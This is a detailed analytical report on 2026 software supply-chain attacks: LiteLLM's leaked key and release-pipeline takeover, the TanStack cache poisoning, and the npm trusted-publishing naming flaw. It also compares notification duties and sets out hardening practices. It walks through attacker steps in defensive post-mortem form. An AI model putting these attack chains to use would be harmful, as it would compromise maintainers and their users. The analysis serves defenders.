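| Duty | Signing key possibly exposed, no data taken | Files on contractors stolen from a data supplier | Malware in an open-source package for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Yes, if it covers the contractors | Not for the maker, unless the attacker also obtained personal data it held |
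| California | No | Yes, for residents whose Social Security numbers or biometric data were stolen | As above |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | Probably not, because the supplier sells a service | Yes for a commercial maker, no for a volunteer |
| SEC | Only if the company is public and the exposure is material, which is unlikely | Only for a public company, if material | Only for a public company, if material |
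| Contract | If it covers suspected exposure | Probably, and it may be the only protection for trade secrets | Usually none with people who use the free version |

After the Axios attack, OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken its signing key. Whether such an exposure is a severe incident depends on how strictly one reads the Act. The definition includes incidents "capable of leading" to malicious code on a user's machine, and a stolen signing key could help an attacker put it there. Brombach likewise considers an incident inside a development environment relevant if it could compromise products in use. A company's lawyers could reply that a key the malware never reached cannot lead to malicious code on a user's machine. They could also cite the Commission's guidance. According to Star's summary, a company is aware of an incident once it is reasonably certain that the incident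 "has compromised" its product's security.

The broader reading is safer to follow. A company rarely knows after 24 hours whether the attacker took a key. OpenAI, for example, announced its conclusion ten days after the malicious release. Under the Act, sending a report does not by itself increase a company's liability, so the company loses little by sending an early warning that turns out to be unnecessary.

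If the reports of what attackers stole from Mercor, the data supplier, are right, the theft counts as a high risk to its contractors under the GDPR and as a notifiable breach in California. Mercor publicly confirmed the attack on March 31. If it already knew then that the attackers had taken personal data, it had until April 3 to inform any European regulator and until April 30 to notify Californians, unless an exception applied. Mercor could argue that on March 31 it knew only of the intrusion.

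Lawyers could also disagree about who had to notify whom. Mercor decides what information to collect when it hires people, which makes it the controller of their files. If an AI company told it exactly what to record for a training project, Mercor may have been only the processor of those recordings. It would then have had to notify the AI company, which would have had its own 72 hours. Data-protection law doesn't cover the training methods that may have been in the same files, because they are not personal data. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on their contracts to learn of that loss.

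**The open-source package.** A poisoned release counts as severe under the Act, however briefly it is available. LiteLLM became aware of the October attack shortly before 13:00 UTC on October 21. If the Act covers LiteLLM, an early warning was due by the same time on October 22, a fuller report by October 24 and a final report about a month later.

The company behind LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer of its paid enterprise release, but its lawyers could argue that the free package on PyPI is a separate, noncommercial product. That argument is weaker if the free package mainly serves to win paying customers. Either way, people who installed the malware would have needed the same warning. If the same malware had reached an unpaid volunteer's library, the volunteer would have had no duty to warn anyone, but a company selling an app that included the poisoned library would have had to report the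 incident in its own product.

Every operator that installed the package also has to find out whether the attacker used the operator's stolen keys to reach personal data. If so, the operator has duties under data-protection laws, even if LiteLLM has none.

### Whether stricter deadlines would help

The case for stricter deadlines is strongest for stolen credentials. Attackers can start testing them within hours, so a notice that meets California's 30-day deadline can still arrive far too late. The GDPR's lack of a fixed limit for processors is harder to defend, because everyone further down the chain has to wait for the processor. A 24-hour limit for telling the controller would settle what counts as "undue" delay.

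Opponents answer that during an emergency companies should be containing the attack instead of writing reports. Early reports can also contain mistakes, as Cursor's did, or alert attackers to unfixed flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* raises the second risk against the SEC's rule. Companies commenting on CIRCIA objected that a broad definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents and that its rules overlap with others, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the GDPR's requirements by extending the deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report to the regulator only if the risk to people is high.

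Most of these objections concern public statements or reports to governments. They are weaker against a short private message asking a customer to replace a particular key, because it takes little time to write and gives outsiders no details of the flaw.

A more basic limitation of shorter deadlines is that they affect only the time after a company becomes aware of a breach. If a company takes *D* days to become aware and the law then allows *L* days for notice, customers may wait *D* + *L* days. Cutting *L* from three days to one shortens the wait by at most two days. Vercel's customers waited at least 50 days, mostly because neither Context.ai nor Vercel knew about the stolen tokens. A shorter deadline also gives companies another reason not to look for breaches. To shorten *D*, the law would have to require companies to keep adequate logs and to check promptly whether a publicly reported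 attack reached them.

There is little direct evidence that notification laws shorten delays. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that US state laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Warnings may have helped people protect themselves, or companies may have become more careful, but the study did not measure how quickly companies gave notice. Delays before such laws existed are hard to measure, because a company that never told anyone about a breach usually left no public date to count from. Researchers can better test the effect of California's change by comparing how long the same kinds of companies took to notify residents before and after January 2026.

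## Secure by design, and why hardening failed at LiteLLM

Secure by design is the principle that a product's maker should build in security and take responsibility for it, rather than leave it to the customer. It concerns the maker's work before an attack succeeds, while most duties to notify begin afterward.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA set out the idea in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which it published with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries in April 2023 and revised that October. The guide gives software makers three principles:

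1. Take ownership of customers' security outcomes. If many customers get hacked through the same confusing setting, the maker should change the product.
2. Be open and accountable, for instance by publishing complete records of flaws.
3. Lead from the top, so that executives treat security as a business goal and pay for it.

The first principle matters most in a supply-chain attack. A law firm can choose strong passwords for the contract assistant, but it cannot stop a compromised scanner from reaching the vendor's publishing keys.

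### Safe defaults and passed audits

Secure by default is a narrower idea than secure by design. It means that a product resists common attacks as delivered, before the customer changes a setting or pays for an extra. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Wiz of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login, though the share among all installations may be lower because the scan covered only public gateways. The operators could have set their own keys, but LiteLLM could also have made the gateway refuse to start without a unique one.

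Wiz also found flaws in the gateway's code. One let an invented token open a session, and Wiz confirmed that it worked on hundreds of gateways. Another let a logged-in user run programs with full control of the host, which is a much bigger problem if the login is a default key. Makers need sound design as well as safe defaults, because customers can't fix every flaw by changing settings.

On September 8, 2026, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, 43 days before its pipeline published malware. For this kind of report, an outside accountant tests whether the security measures a company has described worked over a set period. Auditors usually test samples, so they can easily miss one forgotten key, and the report may have been accurate about everything the auditor examined. A law firm that asks its vendor only for this report still doesn't know who can change the vendor's release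 pipeline.

### Guidance for AI developers

Five texts from NIST, the British government and the European standards body ETSI cover most of what governments and standards bodies recommend.

| Text | Version and status | Main points for supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Version 1.1, February 2022; draft of version 1.2, December 2025 | Separate development environments, restrict access to code, protect releases from tampering |
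| NIST's profile for generative AI | July 2024, a supplement to version 1.1 | Protect model weights, and check training data before using it |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | January 2025, voluntary | 13 principles, including tracking assets and securing the supply chain |
| UK Software Security Code of Practice | May 2025, voluntary | 14 principles, including protecting the build environment, logging changes to it and telling customers about notable incidents |
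| ETSI's baseline requirements for AI | Technical specification, April 2025; European Standard EN 304 223, announced January 2026 | Detailed requirements under the same 13 principles as the UK's AI code |

NIST's guidance remains in place, but the US government has withdrawn two documents that gave it some of its force. President Biden ordered the generative AI profile in 2023, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A 2022 White House memo required companies selling software to federal agencies to attest that they followed NIST's practices. The White House budget office rescinded the memo in January 2026, arguing that the attestations had put compliance ahead of real security, and left each agency to decide what to ask for. A vendor now has to follow NIST's framework only if an agency or another customer writes it into a contract.

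The AI texts add the most to general software guidance when a developer trains or adapts models. Neither of LiteLLM's compromises in 2026 involved training data or model weights. The attackers exploited weaknesses in ordinary software development, which NIST's general framework and the UK's software code already covered.

### LiteLLM's hardening after March

LiteLLM stopped releasing software and began rebuilding its pipeline after a compromised scanner stole its PyPI publishing key in March. Dholakia and Jaff report that within three days it had replaced the affected credentials and deleted about 6,000 open branches (separate working versions of the code). LiteLLM brought in Mandiant to investigate. Its own staff and Veria Labs, another company, each checked the last 20 releases and found no sign of compromise.

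On March 30 it announced the new pipeline, CI/CD v2, which it used to publish version 1.83.0. The plan had four main parts:

- Unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing would each run in a separate environment, so that a poisoned scanner could not read the publishing keys.
- Short-lived credentials would replace permanent ones. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, PyPI checks that an upload comes from a particular workflow in a particular repository, then issues a token that expires within minutes.
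- LiteLLM would pin the pipeline's components to exact hashes and wait before adopting new versions.
- It would sign its releases with a tool called Cosign, so that users could check where they came from.

The security company Penligent also lists Docker release tags that nobody can change after publication. Together, these measures addressed the March attack well. An attacker who repeated it would have found no permanent PyPI key and a scanner that could read nothing valuable.

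LiteLLM kept working on security through the summer. It ran a bug bounty program that paid for reports of supply-chain and other weaknesses. One of the company's own master keys had been public for three months when Dholakia and Jaffer, in *August Townhall Updates*, announced a new Director of Security and reported 79 security fixes that month, 23 of them in how the product protects credentials and other sensitive data.

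### From a leaked key to a signed release

On May 27, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file containing a master key to a public repository. The key gave access to the company's deployment of its Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running coding agents. Wang recounts that LiteLLM quickly noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys it had to revoke, but it never revoked the master key.

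Overwriting the file gave little protection. Anyone could have copied the key while it was visible, and an overwritten commit on GitHub can remain reachable at its old address. Wang's account links to this one. In March, LiteLLM had adopted a tool called zizmor to catch leaked credentials and unpinned dependencies, but zizmor examines GitHub workflows, and the key was in an ordinary configuration file in another repository.

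The platform's agents had to propose code changes on GitHub, so LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and was not limited to that task, so anyone who held it could change every repository and the settings that protected them. LiteLLM could instead have created a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person, with permission only to propose changes.

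On October 10, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive changes. The attacker did not have to, because the token came from GitHub's command-line program, whose user had already passed two-factor authentication.

The attacker then created temporary branches in internal repositories and ran workflows there that copied any secrets the pipeline could read, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker got into several other internal systems, mostly looking for keys to AI providers. That fits the attacker's later tests of users' stolen AWS keys. Martin explains that criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services and leave the owner with the bill, a practice Wiz calls "LLMjacking".

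On October 21, the attacker tried to make the repository that controls releases fetch LiteLLM's code from a different source. The first attempt failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to override and disable the restrictions. Between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, according to The Hacker News, the attacker changed the source from "BerriAI/litellm" to "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike with one extra hyphen.

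A release still needed approval. Normally, an authorized engineer starts it and a special account that works only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports that the hackers used stolen tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. LiteLLM's pipeline built, signed and published the malware as version 1.107.0.

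LiteLLM relaxed the rule so that it could release bug fixes more often and add them to older versions. Slow fixes also hurt customers. In September, one customer's gateway servers repeatedly ran out of memory because of a bug that LiteLLM had fixed in newer code but not in the version the customer was running. But a company can speed up releases without weakening approval, for example by giving a second trusted person a device of their own.

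### What would have stopped it

| What went wrong | Practice that addresses it | How far it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked master key stayed valid for 136 days | Revocation, followed by a test that the old key no longer works | It would have closed this route before the attacker used it |
| An experimental platform held an owner's token | Least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access it needs | The attacker could have proposed changes but not approved them or altered the protections |
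| Workflows on new branches could read engineers' tokens | Keeping personal tokens out of the pipeline, and releasing secrets only to reviewed code | The attacker would have needed another way to get a second identity |
| The attacker disabled the release repository's protections | Alerts on changes to protections, sent where the intruder can't delete them | LiteLLM would have had up to 91 minutes to react |
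| Two stolen tokens could start and approve a release | Approval from an account tied to a physical device | It would have blocked the attacker only while the rule stayed in place |

Revoking the key would have been the easiest of these measures and the most certain to work. LiteLLM had already found the leak and identified the key, so it only needed to revoke it and check that the revocation had worked, as Cline now does.

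Least privilege would have protected LiteLLM even if it forgot the key. With a restricted token, an intruder on the Agent Platform might still have hidden a malicious change in a proposal, and a tired engineer might have approved it, but the company would have had a chance to notice.

The attacker began altering the release pipeline at 3:08 a.m. at LiteLLM's California office, so an alert would have had to wake somebody. A company without night staff could instead suspend publishing automatically for a day whenever someone changes the protections. The suspension would have to run outside GitHub or require a physical key to lift, because otherwise an intruder with an owner's token could turn it off too.

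The approval device has the same problem. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the approval rule if LiteLLM had not already done so. According to Wang, the attacker used separate engineers' accounts because they left fewer conspicuous entries in the logs. LiteLLM's decision that week therefore made the attack less conspicuous, but the attack would probably have been possible anyway.

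### Why the March measures fell short

LiteLLM had several security controls, but they were much less independent than they looked, because the same owner's token could switch them off. LiteLLM said in its first notice about the October attack that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". The failed attempt to get a change approved shows that at least one of them worked as intended.

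Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three controls. If the controls are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If one stolen credential can disable all three, the attacker only needs to steal that credential. If the chance of stealing it is 10%, the attacker is a hundred times more likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason, adding a fourth or fifth control under the same owner account would have helped LiteLLM very little.

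The company had designed its new pipeline to limit the damage from a poisoned component, such as the scanner in March. In October the attacker came in through the account that administers the pipeline. Isolating the build stages didn't help, because the attacker could rewrite them. Short-lived publishing credentials didn't help either, because the attacker could make the pipeline request new ones. Pinning protected the pipeline's components, but the attacker had replaced LiteLLM's own source code. The malicious release also carried LiteLLM's signature.

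Two of the March measures did not fully achieve their aims. LiteLLM had deleted thousands of old branches to prevent attacks through them, but an intruder with write access to the repositories could create new ones. It had also resolved to keep fewer secrets in its pipeline, yet seven months later the pipeline could still read two engineers' personal tokens.

LiteLLM's own explanation starts with an earlier step. Wang calls the incident "a strong illustration" of the danger of not replacing a key that may have leaked, and lists the unrestricted owner's token and the relaxed rule among the steps that followed. On October 30 the company published *What we are changing after October 21*, which explains why the March hardening had not prevented the attack. The company opens by acknowledging that its "own release pipeline" built, signed and published the malware.

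This candor is close to what CISA means by accountability. LiteLLM named its own mistakes, including the decision to relax the release rule, which outsiders might never have discovered. Other companies can check their own systems against this account, which they could not do with a notice that blamed a "sophisticated attacker".

Of its systems, LiteLLM is most likely to have overlooked the Agent Platform. A company that lists its critical systems will include the release pipeline but may leave out an experiment that a few engineers set up to save time. How well the company has to protect an experiment depends on the access it holds, not its purpose. The UK's AI code asks developers to identify, track and protect their assets, and a list that recorded the token's owner rights would have put the Agent Platform near the top.

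### Changes since October

LiteLLM's first response in October was to lock its public registries and remove every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached. It then assumed that the attacker had copied all of its keys and tokens and set about revoking them, including those for outside services and those it had no sign of anyone stealing. In May, it had left a key valid despite knowing that the key had leaked.

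On October 23, LiteLLM replaced the key it used to sign container images. Users had some reason to doubt the new key, since an intruder who controlled LiteLLM's repositories could also have announced one. GitHub can mark a commit as verified after checking the author's signature, but LiteLLM did not report until October 30 that the commit with the new key now showed that mark. On November 15, starting with a development version, it began signing releases without a stored key, so a thief would have no such key to copy. Neither change would have stopped version 1.107.0, because the attacker used the legitimate pipeline to sign it.

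LiteLLM moved its weekly releases from Saturday to Tuesday morning, starting in the week of November 2 (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). More people are at work on a Tuesday to notice a bad release, but the malicious one appeared on a Wednesday before anyone was in the office. LiteLLM also began a one-month trial of a long-term support version, which could reduce the pressure for frequent releases if customers can stay on it and still get important fixes.

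Container users still have an unsafe option that looks like the standard one. Over the summer, LiteLLM advised them to move from the "main-stable" tag to either "latest" or a tag for one exact version. On October 21, both "main-stable" and "latest" pointed to the malware, so operators who had switched to "latest" gained no protection. Recommending mainly exact-version tags would be closer to secure by default.

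On November 12, LiteLLM opened the private registry that Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) had announced in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*. Trail of Bits also finished its review of LiteLLM's code. Both deal with flaws in the product, but the October attacker had not needed a product flaw. A customer deciding whether to trust the next release should instead ask LiteLLM about the pipeline, specifically whether a release again needs the physical device and whether anyone can still remove that requirement with a token alone.

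### Can small open-source teams carry the burden?

Many maintainers could reasonably object that these practices suit companies with staff. A volunteer who maintains a font library alone has nobody else to approve releases and cannot answer alerts overnight. Adding a second maintainer can also be a risk. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. The person who planted it had contributed useful work for about two years and become a trusted co-maintainer, so a rule requiring two people to approve each release would have given the attacker one of the two approvals.

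The objection is much weaker for LiteLLM. The company sells an enterprise version, counts the drug maker Pfizer among its users and had a Director of Security at the time of the attack. The most useful step it missed was revoking a key, which takes minutes. Even a lone volunteer can do that, and can avoid giving an experimental program an owner's token.

Some practices do take more people or money, and one reply is that others should pay for them. LiteLLM received help through Patch the Planet, a program that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to make open-source projects more secure. LiteLLM says that Trail of Bits looked for vulnerabilities, sorted through reports from independent researchers and proposed fixes. This is valuable to any project that gets more bug reports than its staff can handle. But the help is temporary and focused on the code, while LiteLLM's October failures were in routine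 upkeep, such as following up on a list of keys. Paying a part-time maintainer for regular hours would improve upkeep more than another review would, though donors may find it less attractive to fund.

A second reply is that registries and code hosts should make the safe option the default. If PyPI improves a default, hundreds of thousands of projects benefit without their maintainers studying security. PyPI has required two-factor authentication from everyone since January 2024, and in December 2025 npm withdrew its oldest kind of publishing token, which never expired. These measures protect against stolen passwords and forgotten tokens, but they would not have stopped LiteLLM's October release, which came from the authorized pipeline.

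GitHub could have made more difference there. If it had required a fresh confirmation on a physical key before anyone could disable a repository's protections, even with a token, the attacker would have been stuck after the first failed approval. This requirement would break the automated scripts that some companies use to change these settings, but GitHub could let those companies opt out, as long as opting out also required the physical key. Small teams would then have the protection even if they didn't know it existed.

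A third reply is to make companies that profit from a library do part of the work, while volunteers remain free to publish without promising anything. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to take due care when they build other people's components, including free ones, into their products. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code of any fix it has written.

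This is the fairest of the three, because the vendor chose the component and charges customers for the result. The vendor also has the money to isolate a risky tool, which protects its customers even if the maintainer does nothing. But a vendor whose product uses thousands of packages can't examine or support them all. It would have to start with the few that run in the same environment as its keys. For the maker of the contract assistant, those are the gateway and the scanner.

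## What signatures, provenance and inventories prove

Before the maker of the contract assistant installs a new version of its AI gateway, it can compare the file's hash with a known one, check the publisher's signature and read the provenance. Once the gateway is in the product, it can also list the gateway in a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of components, but neither the checks nor the inventory proves that the software is safe.

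| Evidence | What it establishes | An attack it can stop | An attack it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one somebody recorded earlier | Someone swaps the code behind a version tag, as with Trivy in March | The recorded file was already malicious |
| Signature | Whoever controlled a certain key signed the file | A forged copy on a lookalike website | A thief steals the key or takes over the system that signs |
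| Provenance | A certain build system made the file from a certain source | A thief uploads malware from another computer with a stolen token | Malicious code gets into the source or the build |
| Inventory | The maker lists certain parts as being in the product | None directly, but it speeds up the search for a part known to be bad | A poisoned tool that never becomes part of the product |

Signatures, provenance and inventories protect only people who check them. npm will install a package that has no provenance, but the absence can be a useful warning, as it was for the Nx team in 2025. In a 2026 campaign that began with the npm packages keyv and cacheable, attackers typically spread the malware using stolen tokens, and those releases had no provenance. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages while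 the list was still growing. An installer that refuses a release without provenance when earlier releases had it would block this kind of attack.

### Trusted publishing

A stolen publishing token is valuable because it works from any computer until someone revokes it. Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a temporary one. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains how it works on npm, which GitHub owns:

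1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that states where it is running.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

The identity token follows the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. npm has offered trusted publishing to everyone since July 2025, and GitHub lists PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates among the other registries that support it. On npm, trusted publishing also adds provenance automatically, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

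If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing, attackers would have found no permanent PyPI token to steal in March. But malware running inside the release workflow can still steal the workflow's identity token and use it immediately.

Many important packages still don't use trusted publishing. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* is based on only the 27 most-downloaded npm packages in May 2026. It may also have missed some packages that use trusted publishing, because Commit detects it by looking for provenance, which maintainers can turn off.

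### How outside code reached TanStack's release

TanStack had set up trusted publishing for its JavaScript libraries. But on May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 TanStack packages, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to the GitLab Advisory Database. The malware reached OpenAI, among others.

The attack began a day earlier, when someone made a copy of TanStack's Router project and proposed a change to the original. Anyone can do this on GitHub, and a project's automated checks may run on the proposal before a maintainer has looked at it. SLSA, the project behind a standard for build security, describes how the attacker got from there to the release:

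1. One of TanStack's checks ran the outsider's code with the trusted repository's access. It used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, which is dangerous when combined with code from outside.
2. The code put altered files into a cache, where the pipeline kept downloaded packages to save time. The release workflow used the same cache.
3. The next time the release workflow ran, it loaded the altered files. The malware in them read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and published to npm directly, bypassing the workflow's own publishing step.

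The provenance on the malicious TanStack packages correctly named the repository, workflow and main branch, because the malware had run in that workflow. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* reports that the release workflow ran because maintainers had merged unrelated changes. The attack did not require altering the workflow or getting TanStack to accept the attacker's proposal.

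Outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes. TanStack's own monitoring missed it, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

The cache was a known weak point. Attackers had used a cache against Ultralytics in 2024, and Cline's workflows had shared one in the same dangerous way. Two weeks before the TanStack attack, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) listed the shared cache and pull_request_target among the features that recurred in such incidents. It found that the victims' workflows were ordinary and looked like the examples in GitHub's own documentation.

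TanStack was harder on itself, admitting to carelessness because GitHub had warned about pull_request_target for years, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. Both views can be right, since TanStack could have followed the warnings and GitHub could have protected every project at once by changing how the cache worked.

GitHub changed its cache rules on June 26, 46 days after the TanStack attack. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) says that a workflow an outsider can start may still read the main branch's cache but can no longer write to it. This closes the route used against TanStack without any action by maintainers. It does not protect the identity token from malicious code that gets into the release workflow another way, such as through a poisoned dependency.

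### The dispute over level 3

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity said the malicious packages carried valid provenance at SLSA's build level 3. The claim also appeared in other reports. If it were true, a project would have much less reason to work toward level 3.

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. At level 2 of its build standard, software must be built on a hosted platform that signs the provenance. An attacker who uploads an impostor package from elsewhere can't produce provenance from the real project's repository. Level 3 adds isolation, so the platform must make it impossible for a build to:

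- plant false entries in a cache that another build uses
- reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance
- stay behind and influence the build that runs after it.

At level 2, customers have to trust everyone who can influence the project's pipeline. At level 3 they mainly have to trust the platform.

In response to the reports, SLSA said that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. The attack violated all three isolation requirements, and a platform that met them would have blocked the poisoned cache.

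SLSA is defending its own standard, but it is right that a level describes the platform that built the package. The signature on the TanStack provenance could therefore be valid even if the platform did not meet level 3. Someone who wants level 3 protection has to find out which platform built a package and whether that platform isolates its builds.

SLSA also acknowledges that provenance cannot establish whether the code that ran was the code the developers intended to run. If an attacker controls what happens inside a trusted workflow, a customer can't fix this by applying stricter rules to the resulting provenance. The standard doesn't cover the unsafe trigger that let the attacker in, and SLSA notes that attackers can use the same mistake to steal publishing credentials. Level 3 would have stopped the malware from spreading through the cache, but TanStack would still have been running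 outsiders' code with its own access.

On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by having a shared workflow build their software instead of writing their own, so whoever controls that workflow could compromise every project that uses it. Isolation also doesn't help if the platform builds malicious source code, as LiteLLM's pipeline did in October.

### Checks that would have caught the malware

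On June 1, three weeks after the TanStack attack, attackers published more than 30 Red Hat npm packages containing a worm that stole credentials. In *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, an analysis for the security company BoostSecurity, Proulx (2026) explains that the attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's filename but not the branch. The provenance was valid, but nobody checked the temporary branch recorded in it.

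A customer who accepted only releases built from the main branch would have blocked the Red Hat packages but let in the TanStack malware, whose provenance named that branch. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance, so customers can't treat these cases as isolated.

For TanStack, SLSA points to a different warning sign. Both workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, because the tests broke after the malware had used the token. A failed run should not publish anything, so an alert for failed runs that publish would have gone off within minutes. SLSA says such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems optimistic, because outsiders found the malware in about 20 minutes anyway, and any further reduction would have had to come from faster removal.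 An attacker who doesn't break the tests would also avoid the alert.

Independent rebuilding is harder to evade. Someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. Those machines would not have had the poisoned cache, so the two files would have differed. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. Somebody also has to pay for the second build.

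npm has introduced a cheaper safeguard called staged publishing, in which an automated workflow submits a version and a maintainer releases it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains that the maintainer must approve the release with two-factor authentication. Approval is possible only after npm has scanned the package for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A project can limit trusted publishing to staging too. With that limit in place, the token stolen from TanStack could have submitted 84 versions but not released them, and 84 unexpected requests for approval would have been hard to miss.

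Staging is optional, and a stage-only token can still move labels such as "latest", so a thief could point new users to an old version with a known flaw. Trusted publishing has a separate permission for changing these labels, and that permission is off by default, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). npm also plans to block direct publishing with tokens that skip two-factor authentication, with a target date of January 2027.

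### The npm naming flaw

In October 2026 the company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing that let an attacker take over some packages without stealing anything. Bloom called it SlugFest, after "slug", the owner's name and repository's name that together form a repository's address on GitHub.

If a maintainer renames or deletes a repository, somebody else may be able to register the old name. GitHub therefore gives each repository and owner a permanent number, and its identity tokens contain both numbers. npm ignored these numbers and compared only the names. An attacker could therefore register an abandoned name, add a workflow with the expected filename and receive permission to publish the original maintainer's package.

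The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that attackers could exploit the flaw only if nobody had ever published a version from the repository through trusted publishing. After the first such release, npm used the permanent number. A package could be at risk if, for example, its maintainer had set up trusted publishing, kept using an old token and later renamed the repository.

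Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month. If the total is not much above a million, the average package has fewer than a thousand. GitHub already retires the names of some popular repositories, but Myers told Zorz that Bloom had counted only names an attacker could claim. Bloom tested the whole attack on its own packages. It is unknown whether anyone has used it against someone else's.

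A hijacked release would have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository had taken the maintainer's old name, a customer comparing names might not have noticed anything wrong. SLSA's case for level 2 assumes that attackers can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. The naming flaw gave them control of the repository's name, and npm checked only the name.

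Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub fixed it on October 2, 118 days after the report. Bloom says GitHub did not answer six messages after July 8. New trusted-publishing settings now expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes successfully. Publishing ties the settings to the repository's permanent identity, and changing the repository starts a new 48-hour period. The fix leaves much less opportunity for attack, but GitHub did not say whether it also tied settings that maintainers had used before the change to a permanent identity.

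*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) recounts that Bloom also reported blocking a customer's AI agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The package was open to takeover but did not necessarily contain malware.

Other services can avoid the problem by checking the permanent number from the start. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for software companies, introduced its own form of trusted publishing in November. *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions* (Arderne, 2026) explains that customers can pin the permanent numbers of both the owner and the repository, and that the service refuses any workflow started by pull_request_target.

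### Whether an inventory gives customers an earlier warning

An SBOM is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their versions. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. If the law firm had a current SBOM for the contract assistant, it could compare the list with public warnings and learn within hours that the product contained a poisoned version of LiteLLM. The firm could then stop uploading contracts that day, while the vendor was still investigating.

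This would have worked in few of the incidents in which customers had to wait for a company's notice:

| Incident | Where the compromise was | In an SBOM of the finished product? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March and October | A gateway that many products include | Yes, if the list is current and covers transitive dependencies |
| Trivy | A scanner in the build pipeline | No |
| OpenAI, Axios | The workflow that signed the Mac apps | No |
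| OpenAI, TanStack | Two employees' computers | No |
| Vercel | An employee's account, reached through Context.ai | No |
| Claude Code extension | Copies in Cursor's marketplace cache | No |

In most of these cases the poisoned software was a tool, and an SBOM normally lists only what is in the product. Vendors could keep a second inventory of everything that runs in their pipelines and on developers' machines. This inventory would be most useful to a vendor checking whether it had installed a bad package. Customers could also ask for it, but a vendor may reasonably hesitate to give hundreds of law firms a list of the tools that can access its keys.

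Even for the product itself, an SBOM has to be recent. The container image behind LiteLLM's "main-stable" tag changed for about two and a half hours in October, and an SBOM made the day before would have shown only the harmless version. An SBOM also has to include hashes, because version numbers can stay the same when the code changes, as they did when attackers moved Trivy's version tags to malicious code.

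Comparing two inventories can sometimes reveal an attack that nobody has reported. Axios 1.14.1 had a new dependency, plain-crypto-js, which a comparison with the previous version's inventory would have shown. But new dependencies are common, and someone would have had to investigate this one within the three hours before npm removed it.

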